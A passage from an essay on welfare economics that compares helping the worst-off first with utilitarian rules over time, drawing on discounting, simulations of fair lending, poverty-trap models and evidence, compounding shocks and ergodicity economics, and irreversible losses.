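| 25 | 0.957 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 0.978 | 2.2% |
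| 100 | 0.989 | 1.1% |

These limits apply whatever the reason for discounting, be it impatience or the chance that later generations never exist. They also apply if the numbers are additions to a stock and the planner adds up discounted levels over an infinite horizon. An addition in one period raises the level in that period and every later one, so its discounted value is multiplied by 1/(1 − δ). This multiplier is the same for every addition, so it cannot affect the ranking.

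In the ten-person example, long-run growth is about 40% higher under worst-off-first than under the utilitarian rules, but a planner who discounts by more than about 0.6% per period will always prefer the utilitarian rules. That limit is about 7% a year if a period is a month, so a fairly impatient planner could still prefer worst-off-first. If a period is a year, even a planner with a mild preference for the present will choose the utilitarian rules.

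People may also discount at different rates. Suppose we add up each person's own discounted total in the two-person example. The first person loses by switching from U to R, and the second gains. If the first has a discount factor of 0.7 and the second 0.9, the loss is 11.7 and the gain is 37.7, so R is better. If we swap the factors, the loss is 22.3 and the gain is 8.3, so U is better. The ranking changes even though the average factor is 0.8 in both cases, because the more patient person's interests count for more.

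That person's influence also grows over time. After 20 periods, a unit of welfare for someone with a discount factor of 0.9 counts about 150 times as much as a unit for someone with a factor of 0.7. The best plan can therefore start with a different strategy from the one it later follows. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which the plan with the highest total welfare departs from the long-term strategy for two steps and then follows it permanently. In another example, the best plan follows the long-term strategy from the start.

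### Crossings in lending and selection

Researchers who study fairness in algorithmic decisions have found similar conflicts between early and late results. Their models mostly compare groups, such as men and women applying for loans, so they do not test maximin, which concerns the worst-off individual. The models still provide evidence about how long a transient can last and whether a crossing has to occur.

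*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) models an institution, such as a university, that gains from selecting qualified people and loses from selecting unqualified ones. If the institution must select the same share of each of two groups, its best option is sometimes to accept some unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. This makes it worse off at first, but being selected can also affect how many people in that group are qualified later.

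Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the institution can gain more in total over an infinite horizon with the requirement than without it, if the requirement makes the groups equal fast enough. Suppose the groups are the same size, and a qualified person is worth 1 to the institution and an unqualified person −1. If the gap between the groups would close by 10% per period without the requirement, their condition is met if the gap closes by at least 30% per period with it. If the institution instead meets the requirement by turning away qualified people from the advantaged group, its long-run utility is never higher than it would have been without the requirement.

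A short-sighted policy can also keep its lead. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) simulated a bank that lends to two racial groups, using real credit scores and assumed patterns for how lending changes them. A lender that retrained at every step to maximise immediate profit stayed ahead on accumulated utility under every pattern compared, though its accumulated unfairness was also high. This is limited evidence against a crossing in total welfare, because "utility" here means the bank's profit and leaves out what borrowers gain. The far-sighted lender also had to approve creditworthy applicants from both groups at nearly equal rates, so it could not pursue long-run profit alone.

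In the same simulations, two far-sighted policies did switch rank on accumulated unfairness. One maximised borrowers' ability to repay, and the other maximised profit subject to the equal-approval constraint. In the setting where only approved loans affected credit scores, the first policy was fairer for about 40 steps and then much less fair.

*Simulating Eutopia* (July 2026) models 12,000 men and 12,000 women over 3,000 episodes of 200 lending steps each. A lender that maximised profit alone earned more than any other trained lender, but the gap between men's and women's average wealth grew from 13 units to about 1,180. D'Amour and colleagues had not found this kind of long-run harm from a profit-maximising lender in an earlier simulation.

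Three other lenders in the study aimed for equal opportunity, measured by the approval rates of creditworthy men and women. They kept the wealth gap below 150 for the first 900, 1,700 and 2,700 episodes, and then it widened to between 208 and 1,087. All three would have looked successful if the simulation had stopped after 900 episodes. The gap reopened because wealthier people applied more often, so equal approval rates still gave the richer group more loans.

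One lender in the study came closer to maximin, because its reward included the wealth created for whichever group was poorer on average. It favoured women early on, and they overtook men in wealth. It then came to approve nearly everyone, and because the wealthier group applied more often, women's lead grew to about 3,080 units. A maximin rule for individuals could behave quite differently, because a group's average can rise while its poorest members gain nothing.

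### What a short pilot can show

Suppose a planner tries both kinds of rule for ten periods in the ten-person example. Total welfare reaches 77 under the utilitarian rules and 32 under worst-off-first. These totals accurately measure how much welfare worst-off-first loses early on, but they are a poor guide to whether it eventually catches up. In this example, it catches up in period 226. If decay were 1 at every welfare level, it would never catch up, yet the totals after ten periods would be 77 and 31. Ordinary luck would easily hide that one-unit difference.

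To predict a crossing, the planner has to estimate how much worst-off-first loses initially, how long the losses last, and how much it gains later. A pilot can measure the initial loss directly. The later gain is harder to measure because it depends mainly on how much people's losses without help shrink once they are well off, and few participants will become well off during a short trial.

Wu and colleagues suggest supplementing pilots with studies that follow people's incomes over many years. Such studies can compare the losses of people who are already well off with those of people who are not. But people who are well off now may lose less for reasons other than their income, such as better health or richer relatives, so someone whom the programme lifts to the same income might not become equally secure.

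The timing is also sensitive to small errors in estimating the return at the bottom. If the return is 11 instead of 12, worst-off-first takes the lead in period 296 instead of 226. If it is 10, worst-off-first takes the lead in period 424. The survival condition holds in all three cases, so a planner who misjudges the return could still correctly predict which rule wins in the long run but be badly wrong about when it takes the lead.

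A pilot's estimates also depend on how it chooses whom to help. Rateike and colleagues simulated 50,000 loan records under different lending rules, with repayment known only for approved applicants, and used them to estimate how credit scores change. Policies based on these estimates earned similar profits, but the policy based on a biased lender's records was less fair than the one based on records from a lender that approved people at random. Similarly, a welfare pilot that helps only the worst-off cannot measure what help does for anyone else. Choosing participants at random from across the range of welfare would make this possible, but some of the help would go to people who need it less.

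## Poverty traps, where helping the poorest first can leave the poor worse off later

In the survival case, worst-off-first starts with a smaller total and overtakes the utilitarian rules later. A poverty trap can produce the opposite reversal, where giving priority to the poorest does more good at first and less later. This can happen even if we judge policies only by how poor people fare. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie 2014) describes a poverty trap as self-reinforcing mechanisms through which poverty today causes poverty in the future. If such traps exist, much poverty is needless, because a single large push could have lasting effects.

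### How a trap works

Ikegami, Carter and colleagues (2018), in *Poverty Traps and the Social Protection Paradox*, model a trap of the kind that economists have looked for among the herders of northern Kenya. Each household can earn its living by a basic method that works at any scale, or by an advanced method with a fixed cost. A household with ability α and capital k (livestock, for example) earns

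αk^0.3 with the basic method, and

αk^0.45 − 0.45 with the advanced one.

A household of middling ability (α = 1.07) with 1 unit of capital earns 1.07 with the basic method and 0.62 with the advanced one. With 10 units, it earns 2.13 with the basic method and 2.57 with the advanced one. The advanced method earns more above about 4.75 units.

Nobody in the model can borrow, so a household must save to reach the 4.75 units of capital at which it changes methods. But the reward for saving falls along the way. One more unit of capital would raise yearly income by about 0.16 at 2.8 units and by only 0.11 just below 4.75. Just above 4.75, it would add 0.20 because the household has changed methods. A household close to the switch will cut its consumption for a few years to get there. One that is far away would have to go without for too long, so it stays at a low steady state, which is 2.8 units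 for this household. The best plan changes from staying at the low steady state to saving for the switch at a threshold between these two levels of capital.

Shocks make the trap worse. Each year a household has a 10% chance of losing between a tenth and three-tenths of its capital. A loss can push it below the threshold, where it stops saving and runs down what it has left. The prospect of losses also raises the threshold, because saving is less worthwhile if a drought may wipe out the savings. Ikegami and colleagues report that risk and shocks together reduce the discounted income of middle-ability households by about 25%. Roughly nine-tenths of that loss comes from households giving up on saving in anticipation of shocks, and the rest from the shocks themselves.

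Only some poor households in the model are in this position. Those with low ability end up poor however much capital they start with, because the advanced method is never worthwhile for them. Those with high ability eventually escape poverty from any starting point. Only the middle group can either escape or end up poor, depending on starting capital and luck.

### Needs-based aid and triage

Ikegami and colleagues simulated an economy of 300 such households over about 60 years. A quarter had low ability, half middling and a quarter high. Each household began with a random amount of capital between 0.1 and 10 units, unrelated to its ability. An aid agency could spend 2.5% of the economy's initial income each year, which was too little to bring every poor household up to the poverty line.

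Under needs-based aid, the agency gave money only to households below the poverty line, and the poorest received the most. This is close to the worst-off-first rule. Under the alternative, which Ikegami and colleagues call triage, the agency spent its budget in a fixed order:

1. It restored households that a shock had just pushed below the threshold, starting with those closest to it.
2. It lifted middle-ability households that were already below the threshold, again starting with the closest.
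3. It divided anything left over among the poor according to need.

Without aid, the share of households using the advanced method fell from about 60% to 40%, and poverty grew. Needs-based aid hardly changed the number of poor households, but it reduced the poverty gap, which is the average shortfall below the poverty line as a share of that line, counting households above the line as zero. But after about ten years the gap began to rise steadily, because more households had become poor and each received less aid.

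The poverty gap and inequality were both lower under needs-based aid than under triage for the first eight to ten years, and lower under triage after that. By year fifty, triage had eliminated nearly all the poverty that households were capable of escaping. The share of households in poverty levelled off at 25% because the model gives a quarter of households too little ability to escape. National income was also higher under triage in the long run.

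The poverty gap differs from both maximin and the utilitarian sum. It ignores gains above the poverty line and counts one household's large shortfall the same as two shortfalls of half the size. Ikegami and colleagues also got similar results with a utilitarian measure of welfare. They found that neither mixing the two kinds of aid nor letting the agency borrow against later budgets removed the conflict between the early and later years.

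### Why the ranking reverses

A simpler example shows how a fixed budget produces the reversal. Suppose 20 households are permanently poor, each 1 unit short of the poverty line, and the agency has 10 units to spend each year. Every year a shock hits two more households. If the agency gives each of them 2 units right away, they recover for good. Otherwise they too become permanently poor, each 1 unit short of the line.

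A needs-based agency divides its 10 units among all the poor. A triage agency spends 4 units on the two households that the shock has just hit and divides the other 6 among the original 20.

| Year | Poor households (needs-based) | Aid to each (needs-based) | Aid to each (triage) | Total shortfall left (needs-based) | Total shortfall left (triage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 12 | 14 |
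| 2 | 24 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 16 | 14 |
| 7 | 34 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 24 | 14 |
| 15 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 40 | 14 |

The total shortfall is smaller under triage from year 3, but the original 20 households receive less aid each year until year 7, and their total aid since the start remains lower until year 15. A measure that covers the whole population can therefore favour triage well before the people who were poor at the start benefit. Ikegami and colleagues say that the poor are better off under triage after eight to ten years, but a smaller poverty gap would not be enough to establish this.

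This is the opposite of the survival result because help has different effects in the two models. In Wu and colleagues' model, everyone loses welfare in any period without help, however well off they are. In the trap model, a household above the threshold stays level or grows without help, so one well-timed transfer can have a permanent effect and leave more of the budget for others. Under the survival condition, there is also enough help to lift everyone from any starting point, whereas in the trap model, aid to households far below the threshold relieves their poverty for a year but rarely lifts them out of it. Help achieves most for households in the middle, as it does in Wu and colleagues' case of diminishing returns.

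The conflict also depends on the size of the budget. With 24 units a year, the agency in the example could rescue the two new households and bring the other 20 up to the poverty line.

### What a far-sighted maximin planner would do

Over a long enough horizon, a maximin planner might also choose triage over helping the worst-off first. In the example, the worst-off are always among the original 20 households. If the planner judges each policy by the lowest income any household has in any year, needs-based aid is better for horizons of up to six years and triage is better from seven. If the planner adds up each household's income over time and compares the lowest totals, triage is better from fifteen years.

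This leaves the poorest worse off in the early years. In year 1 they receive a third less than they would under needs-based aid, and anyone who dies in the first few years never receives the later benefit. If different people are poor in each period, the later benefit goes to people other than those who received less at the start. A planner who applied maximin to each year separately would start with needs-based aid, and by year 7 would have 34 poor households to support instead of 20.

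### Objections to triage

To follow the triage rule, the agency has to know every household's ability, capital and recent losses, as well as the threshold for each level of ability. Ikegami and colleagues call these requirements daunting and present the rule as a thought experiment. An earlier paper, *Poverty traps and social protection* (Barrett, Carter and Ikegami, 2008), made the more cautious claim that "modestly regressive targeting" based on such thresholds may reduce poverty more in the long run. If the agency misjudges the threshold, it takes aid away from the poorest without getting the lasting benefit.

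Households may also change their behaviour once they expect to be rescued. In the simulations above, households don't expect rescue, but Ikegami and colleagues then dropped this assumption. Some poor households saved more, because protection made it worth trying to escape poverty. But many middle-ability households saved until they reached the threshold and then stopped.

They stopped because protection raises the expected loss on savings just above the threshold. Without protection, shocks destroy an average of 1.7% of a household's capital each year. With protection, a household exactly at the threshold loses nothing, because the agency makes up any loss. A household slightly above it loses its small surplus whenever a shock hits, which happens one year in ten, because the agency restores it only to the threshold. The first savings above the threshold therefore carry an expected loss of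 10% a year, which works like a tax.

Ikegami and colleagues suggest subsidised insurance as a remedy, which would pay out on an outside signal such as a drought, regardless of what each household had lost. In a related model, the government pays half the premium for all but the wealthiest households and also brings every poor household up to the poverty line. This costs more than cash transfers alone at first, but the present value of its cost over the whole period is 16% lower. The poorest don't have to wait, because the government spends more early on instead of reducing their aid. However, the model assumes that payouts match actual losses fairly closely, and demand for such insurance in northern Kenya has been modest.

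A third objection is that triage puts low-ability households last in line for aid, even though they depend on it most because, in the model, they can never earn their way out of poverty. They did nothing to deserve this. Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment also seems to apply to them, since they might not have been able to agree in advance to eight or ten years of reduced aid to keep better-off households from becoming poor.

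The long-run advantage of triage depends partly on how reduced aid affects the poorest. Ikegami and colleagues treat ability as fixed from the start of adult life, but they note that a later version of the model lets poor nutrition reduce the ability of the next generation. If that happens, cutting aid to the poorest increases the number of people who can never escape poverty, which reduces that advantage. There is evidence of such damage from Zimbabwe, where households ate less during a severe drought to protect their livestock, and some of their young children never made up the lost growth (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2026, *Poverty Traps*).

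Wu and colleagues cite a similar case, an Austrian algorithm for job seekers. The public employment service planned to favour people with middling chances of finding work, reasoning that people with good chances would find it anyway and that support would make little difference to people with poor chances. Austria's data protection authority blocked the system in August 2020, before its planned national launch, and the case was still in the courts in late 2023.

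The Austrian policy follows the same order of priority as triage, but triage's long-run justification may not apply to it. A middling chance of finding work doesn't mean someone is near a threshold beyond which they will keep advancing without help. If support only raises the chance of finding the next job, the policy is a version of largest-gain-first, and those with the poorest prospects have no reason to expect more support later. An algorithm can also misclassify people, and anyone it wrongly places in the bottom group loses support that could have helped them.

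### The search for real traps

The case for triage depends on whether thresholds exist and whether anyone can find them. Some of the best evidence comes from herding communities in East Africa. Bandiera and colleagues describe a study that followed 55 households in rural Ethiopia for 17 years and found a threshold at 15 to 20 cattle. A household needed at least that many to migrate to better pastures each season. Studies in northern Kenya found similar patterns. As in the model, herders in these places have little access to credit and little to invest in except livestock.

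Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Kraay and McKenzie concluded in 2014 that traps of this kind are rare and largely limited to remote or otherwise disadvantaged areas. Bandiera and colleagues also report a study that followed 7,500 rural Indian households for some thirty years and found no threshold. Upper-caste households were converging to a level of wealth three times that of disadvantaged castes. Poverty can therefore last for generations without a trap, and one large transfer would not end such poverty.

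*Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2021) found what looked like much stronger evidence of a poverty trap in rural Bangladesh. In randomly chosen villages, the development organisation BRAC had given very poor women a large asset, usually a cow. Four years later, households that had started with more than about $504 in assets, including the cow, had tended to gain more, while those that had started with less had tended to lose some of what they had. The cow was worth about $490, so whether a household escaped poverty or fell back into it seemed to depend on a few dollars' worth of other equipment, such as a cart or a shed. After eleven years, the gap between the two groups had widened.

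In Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, the economist David McKenzie objects that even the higher steady state in this study is only about $800 in assets, compared with about $410 for the lower one, so the trap would explain only why some poor people are slightly less poor than others. He also doubts that people outside remote areas have only two ways of making a living. If there are many activities with different costs, a household can move up through small investments and never needs one it can't afford.

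Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, looked for the same pattern in seven similar programmes in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. They found no convincing evidence of a threshold in any of the seven. They then reanalysed the original Bangladeshi data and raised two problems.

The first is that Balboni and colleagues measured assets on a logarithmic scale. About 8% of households reported no assets after four years, and zero has no logarithm, so Balboni and colleagues divided assets (in taka, the local currency) by 1,000 and added 1 before taking logs. The choice of divisor strongly affects how much a fall to zero counts. A household that goes from 10,000 taka to nothing falls by 2.4 on this scale, but would fall by 0.7 with a divisor of 10,000 and by 9.2 with a divisor of 1. Households at every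 starting level gained on average when the divisor was 10,000 or when assets were measured in taka without logs, but lost on average when the divisor was 1. Of the five versions in Karlan and colleagues' main comparison, only the original produced a threshold.

The second problem is that whether a household counted as above the threshold depended partly on where it lived. Balboni and colleagues valued each cow at the typical local price, and nearly half the households lived in areas where the cow's value alone put them above the threshold. Among households that had reported no assets before the programme, 769 counted as above it and 780 as below. Areas with cheap cows were also poorer and more exposed to river erosion. When Karlan and colleagues analysed areas with cheap and expensive cows separately, the jump in asset growth near the threshold largely disappeared. Even among households that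 had not received a cow, assets grew faster where cows were expensive. The apparent effect of starting assets may therefore have been due to differences between areas.

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in a reply also called *Why do people stay poor?*, accept that the average curve changes with the scale, but argue that it is a poor test on either scale. If households differ in ability, averaging them can make a threshold appear where nobody faces one, or hide one that some households do face. They put more weight on comparisons with villages that did not receive the programme, and on a test of whether the chance of losing assets drops suddenly at some level of wealth. They say this test rejects a return to a single steady state both where cows are cheap and where they are expensive. Karlan and colleagues had also found this when they divided households into ten groups of equal size,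 but not when they used equally wide bands of wealth.

Neither side claims to have settled the question. Karlan and colleagues think thresholds certainly exist for some households, and Balboni and colleagues say they can't tell which households were trapped or where they live. This is a serious problem for triage, because an agency needs that information to decide whom to help first.

### Randomising the size of the push

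A cleaner test is to randomly give similar households transfers of different sizes. *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?* (Assaad, Osman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,469 poor households in southern Egypt. Some received assets worth about $700, some half as much, and some nothing. The half-transfer group also got less of most other support, such as cash and home visits. If a threshold lay between the two amounts, the larger transfer should have carried more households across it, and those households' assets should have grown faster afterwards.

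Assaad and colleagues found no sign of a poverty trap. After 40 months, the full transfer had increased household assets by about 13,200 Egyptian pounds and the half transfer by about 8,200, so half the transfer produced more than half the gain. After the transfer, assets grew, if anything, slightly faster in the half-transfer group. Yet within each group, assets tended to grow faster in households that had started with more. Researchers who tested only one transfer size could have mistaken that pattern for a trap.

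The experiment can detect only thresholds between the wealth levels the two transfers produced. A cow cost about two and a half times as much as the full transfer, so a threshold at the price of a cow could still exist. Most households chose goats or sheep, and these intermediate investments may prevent a trap from forming.

### Whom to help if only some are trapped

In *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, Jee combined data from 27 randomised programmes in 17 countries, covering 75,000 households. The average pattern of asset growth had more than one steady state in 60% of the studies. But once he allowed for differences in ability and for households that cut their consumption to save, only about a quarter of households in a typical study were trapped. Many of the others were either below the asset threshold but able to save enough to cross it, or so unproductive that no transfer would have kept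 them above it.

Jee then calculated which transfers a far-sighted utilitarian planner would choose to maximise welfare over time. The planner could have favoured households near the threshold, but more than 95% of the best policies gave the most to the poorest. An extra dollar is worth more to a very poor household, and in these calculations that usually outweighed the lasting benefit of pushing someone else across a threshold. The result relies on a calibrated model in which greater ability raises output by the same proportion at every level of assets. Assaad and colleagues add that Jee's estimates still compare households with different assets, the kind of comparison that would have been misleading in Egypt. Even so, the result is the most direct evidence against triage as a general policy, though triage may still be justified in places like northern Kenya, where the evidence for thresholds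 is better.

Jee also tested a rule that gives aid to the households that consume least. It raised welfare by 18%, compared with 23% for the best policy, and an agency can follow it without knowing anyone's ability or threshold. Bandiera and colleagues explain that a household may consume little because it is saving to escape the poverty trap, which makes extra money especially useful to it. When an agency ranks households by consumption instead of assets, the household that ranks as worst off can also be the one about to cross the threshold.

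## Shocks that average out, shocks that compound and losses that cannot be undone

In the poverty-trap model, a drought can leave a small herder poor for good, while a neighbour with more cattle recovers in a few years. How repeated shocks affect the ranking of maximin and the sum also depends on how each shock combines with the next. Luck tends to even out if gains and losses are added together, but if they multiply, most people can become poorer while average wealth rises. Some losses, such as death or bankruptcy, leave no chance of recovery.

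### When gains and losses add up

Almost every public decision makes someone worse off. The economists John Hicks (1941) and Mitchell Polinsky (1972) gave a reason to accept such losses. If a society keeps taking decisions whose total benefits exceed their total costs, people who lose from one decision will gain from others, and nearly everyone will eventually be better off. DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, points out that this claim is more demanding than the utilitarian one, because a utilitarian can accept that some people end up worse off. Economists usually apply the argument to monetary benefits, but it works the same way for welfare.

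Suppose each decision changes each person's welfare by m on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that a person's luck in one decision has no bearing on the next. After n decisions, a person's total gain averages nm, with a standard deviation of s√n. The average therefore grows faster than the spread. Among N people, the unluckiest is typically no more than about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average, so even that person is likely to have gained after about

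n = 2s² ln(N) / m²

decisions. If m is 1, s is 10 and there are a million people, this is about 2,760:

| Decisions taken | Average gain per person | Share of people worse off than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 100 | 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 400 | 2.3% |
| 900 | 900 | 0.13% |
| 2,760 | 2,760 | probably nobody |

If a planner could choose only between this series of decisions and doing nothing, sum-maximisation would therefore favour the series from the start, while maximin would favour doing nothing until about the 2,760th decision. The worst-off person's position gets worse before it improves, and after about 600 decisions whoever has been unluckiest is about 600 units down.

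If the alternative is a cautious policy that gives everyone 0.5 per decision for certain, rather than doing nothing, the worst-off person needs about four times as many decisions to come out ahead, or 11,000. If a government takes 50 such decisions a year, that would take 220 years, which is longer than anyone lives. Coming out ahead of doing nothing would take 55 years, and few people would live long enough to benefit.

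Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, simulated societies that carry out up to 100 projects, all with benefits greater than their costs. Taxpayers shared the costs roughly as they share US income tax, and each project gave equal benefits to a random group of people. After about 20 projects, around 90% of people were ahead, and further projects hardly raised that share. The top tenth of earners paid about 70% of the costs without receiving larger benefits, so most of those who did not come out ahead were probably rich. When everyone paid the same, nearly everyone came out ahead. Even when 40% of projects cost more than they were worth, an average of 78% of people gained.

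The argument fails when the same people keep losing. Suppose each decision gives 3 units to each of 90 people and takes 17 from each of the other ten, so that the total rises by 100. If chance picks ten new losers each time, even the unluckiest of the 100 people is likely to be ahead after about 330 decisions. If the same ten people lose every time, the total rises just as much, but each of those ten is 17,000 units down after 1,000 decisions.

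Zerbe and Scott tested a milder version, in which winning from one project made people more likely to win from the next. When each win or loss changed a person's odds by less than 10%, at least 90% of people finished ahead in 91% of simulations. When the change could be as large as 30%, that happened in only 60% of simulations. Real losses often fall repeatedly on the same people, for example when a region depends on an industry that successive trade agreements expose to competition.

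Even when shocks are independent, a longer horizon never improves the worst possible outcome. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson describes offering a colleague a coin bet that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets in a row. The series has less than a 1% chance of losing money, but the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible loss would refuse the series however long it was. So maximin comes to favour the decisions above only if the planner applies it to likely outcomes rather than to every possible run of bad luck.

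Samuelson also proved that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during a series of such bets, they must refuse the whole series. Similarly, if a planner who gives extra weight to the worse-off would reject each decision in a series, however well or badly off people were by then, the planner must reject the whole series.

In Samuelson's view, the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. The chance of losing would still be under 1%, and the largest possible loss would be $100. Each of an insurer's owners reduces their risk in the same way when more owners share the losses on the same ships. Insuring more ships without adding owners makes a loss less likely but increases the largest loss each owner could suffer.

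### When gains and losses multiply

A herd, a store of seed or an investment tends to grow or shrink in proportion to its size. Suppose each person's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each period, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so expected total wealth grows by 5% per period. But one good period and one bad one turn 100 into 90, whichever comes first, so someone who has as many good periods as bad ones loses about 5% per period.

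If everyone starts with 1, expected wealth per person is about 131 after 100 periods, but the typical person has 0.005. Only 14% of people have more than they started with. Most of the expected total comes from people with about 71 good periods, and the chance of having that many is about 1 in 60,000. After about 125 periods, the chance of an equally high share of good periods is one in a million. A society of a million people may then have nobody that lucky, so its actual total starts to fall behind the expected one.

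Sharing changes the typical person's outcome. Suppose two people start with 100 each, and in each of two periods one gains 50% and the other loses 40%. If they don't share and their luck switches, they both end up with 90, for a total of 180. If the same person gains twice, they end up with 225 and 36, for a total of 261. The average of the two totals is 220.5. If they share equally after each period, they have 105 each after the first and 110.25 each after the second, for a total of 220.5 whether or not their luck switches.

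So sharing leaves the expected total unchanged, but the total no longer depends on one person being lucky twice. Over many periods, this changes the typical result a lot. The table shows growth per period when people share equally within groups of different sizes, using the power means discussed earlier as objectives between the sum and the minimum. The figures are for a society with so many groups that chance averages out across them.

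| People who share | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Power mean with p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | −5.1% | −14.3% |
| 2 | +5.0% | −0.2% | −5.6% |
| 3 | +5.0% | +1.6% | −2.0% |
| 10 | +5.0% | +4.0% | +3.0% |

The geometric mean gives the growth of typical wealth, which turns positive once three people share. The columns can also be used to compare this risky investment with a safe asset that neither grows nor shrinks. Without sharing, a planner who maximises average wealth prefers the risky investment, while planners with p at 0 or −1 prefer the safe asset, and the gap between their valuations widens exponentially. If people share in groups of ten, all three planners prefer the risky investment.

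Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, derived the general result for shocks that arrive continuously. Let μ be the growth rate of expected wealth and σ the size of the random fluctuations. Over a long time, someone who doesn't share grows at

μ − σ²/2,

while each member of a group of N equal sharers grows at

μ − σ²/(2N).

They wanted to explain why cooperation evolves, for example when single cells first combined into larger organisms. Cells that share nutrients eventually outgrow similar cells that don't, even if sharing makes them no more efficient.

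The model assumes that cooperation uses up no wealth, as Peters and Adamou acknowledge. In the coin example, sharing would no longer raise the typical growth of a group of ten if it used up about 9% of the group's wealth in every period. The benefit is also smaller when shocks hit people together. If any two people's shocks have a correlation of one half, even a group of unlimited size recovers only half the growth lost to fluctuations. Sharing within a country therefore helps little when a harvest fails across the whole country.

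People with better prospects may still gain from sharing with others. If two people face fluctuations of the same size, σ, the one with the higher expected growth does better in the long run by sharing as long as the difference in growth is less than σ²/2. When σ is 40%, the difference can be up to eight percentage points per period. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) found that when people differ and share only with their neighbours in a network, the result also depends on who is connected to whom.

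Sharing is hardest to sustain just after someone has been lucky. In the two-person example, the person with 150 has to give up 45. Leaving would raise that person's expected wealth at every later date. But typical wealth would shrink by 5% per period alone and by only 0.2% in the pair, so staying would be the better choice by the eighth period. A lucky person with a shorter horizon would have no financial reason to stay.

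The model also assumes that growth has no limits. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) notes that the model fits poorly where gains are additive or where space or resources are scarce.

### The dispute over maximising growth

Ole Peters and his collaborators argue from the difference between expected and typical wealth that economists have mistakenly relied on averages across possible outcomes. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across all possible outcomes, and wealth that compounds is not ergodic. In their approach, called ergodicity economics, they recommend maximising the growth rate that one person would experience over a long time. When wealth compounds, this is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm in 1738 as a measure of what money is worth to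 people. Peters (2011) argues in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that Bernoulli had thereby adopted the growth rate without realising it.

Paul Samuelson had objected to maximising growth decades earlier. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, he conceded that someone who maximises growth will almost surely end up richer than someone with a different attitude to risk. But he argued that a strategy can finish ahead in nearly every case without offering the best prospects, because the size of the gains and losses in the remaining cases also matters. He concluded that only someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth should maximise the growth rate.

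Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows how much this matters for an investor who divides money between a safe and a risky asset. Suppose the risky asset returns 4 percentage points more on average, with a volatility of 20%. Someone who maximises growth should put everything into the risky asset. Under standard theory, someone with logarithmic utility should do the same, but someone four times as risk-averse should invest only a quarter of their money in it. Toda adds that the growth rule does not determine what people should do once they also earn an income and decide how much to spend in each period.

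Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time, since it applies equally to a choice made only once. They also give an example in which the process with the higher average growth rate is plainly the worse choice. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds. In the first, every round divides their wealth by 1,000, which leaves a tiny fraction of a cent. In the second, each round has a 99.99% chance of multiplying their wealth by 10, but otherwise wipes out practically all of it. The second process gives a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million, yet its average growth rate is lower because that rate is an average of logarithms, in which a near-total loss counts very heavily.

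The example depends on the short horizon. The disaster becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900 rounds, and until it happens, the process with the lower long-run growth rate is far ahead. Anyone who expects to stop well before then would choose the wrong process by comparing long-run growth rates.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust to compounding. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that participants' choices fitted roughly linear utility when gains were additive and roughly logarithmic utility when they were multiplicative. Commenting on an earlier version, Doctor and colleagues object that only ten of each participant's 312 choices counted towards the final payment, while the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one. Participants may also have been more cautious because multiplicative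 gains are harder to work out. Even if the finding is right, how people choose does not establish what a planner should aim for.

Eden, L. Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why the disagreement doesn't fade as the horizon grows. For the standard family of utility functions, long-run expected utility depends almost entirely on histories with one particular share of good periods, which is usually not the typical share. In the coin example, that share is 71% for a planner whose utility is proportional to wealth, the typical 50% if utility is logarithmic, and 29% for a more cautious planner who values wealth w at −1/w. Histories with 71% or 29% good periods become ever rarer as the horizon grows, but their consequences become large enough to offset their rarity.

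In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality* (2020), Bouchaud and Farmer reject part of Peters's critique but agree that economists have paid too little attention to non-ergodic processes. They connect these processes with today's extreme inequality of wealth.

The case for sharing does not depend on who is right about ergodicity economics. Peters and Adamou's formula is correct whatever people should maximise. If an extra unit of wealth is worth less to the rich, sharing also raises expected total welfare, which gives a utilitarian a reason to support it. A utilitarian who looked only at expectations would be indifferent if welfare were proportional to wealth.

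### When a loss is final

Polinsky assumed that no loss, or series of losses, would "bankrupt" a person and keep them from taking part in later decisions. DeMartino argues that many real harms do not fit that assumption. People can lose their lives, their health or their community because of a policy, and later gains in income may not replace these. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, defends the long-run argument by asking whether we would rather be born into a society that forbids every harmful innovation and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation and reaches $137. Most of us would choose the second, but that does not show that its members had to bear every loss along the way. McCloskey herself mentions a safety net like Norway's.

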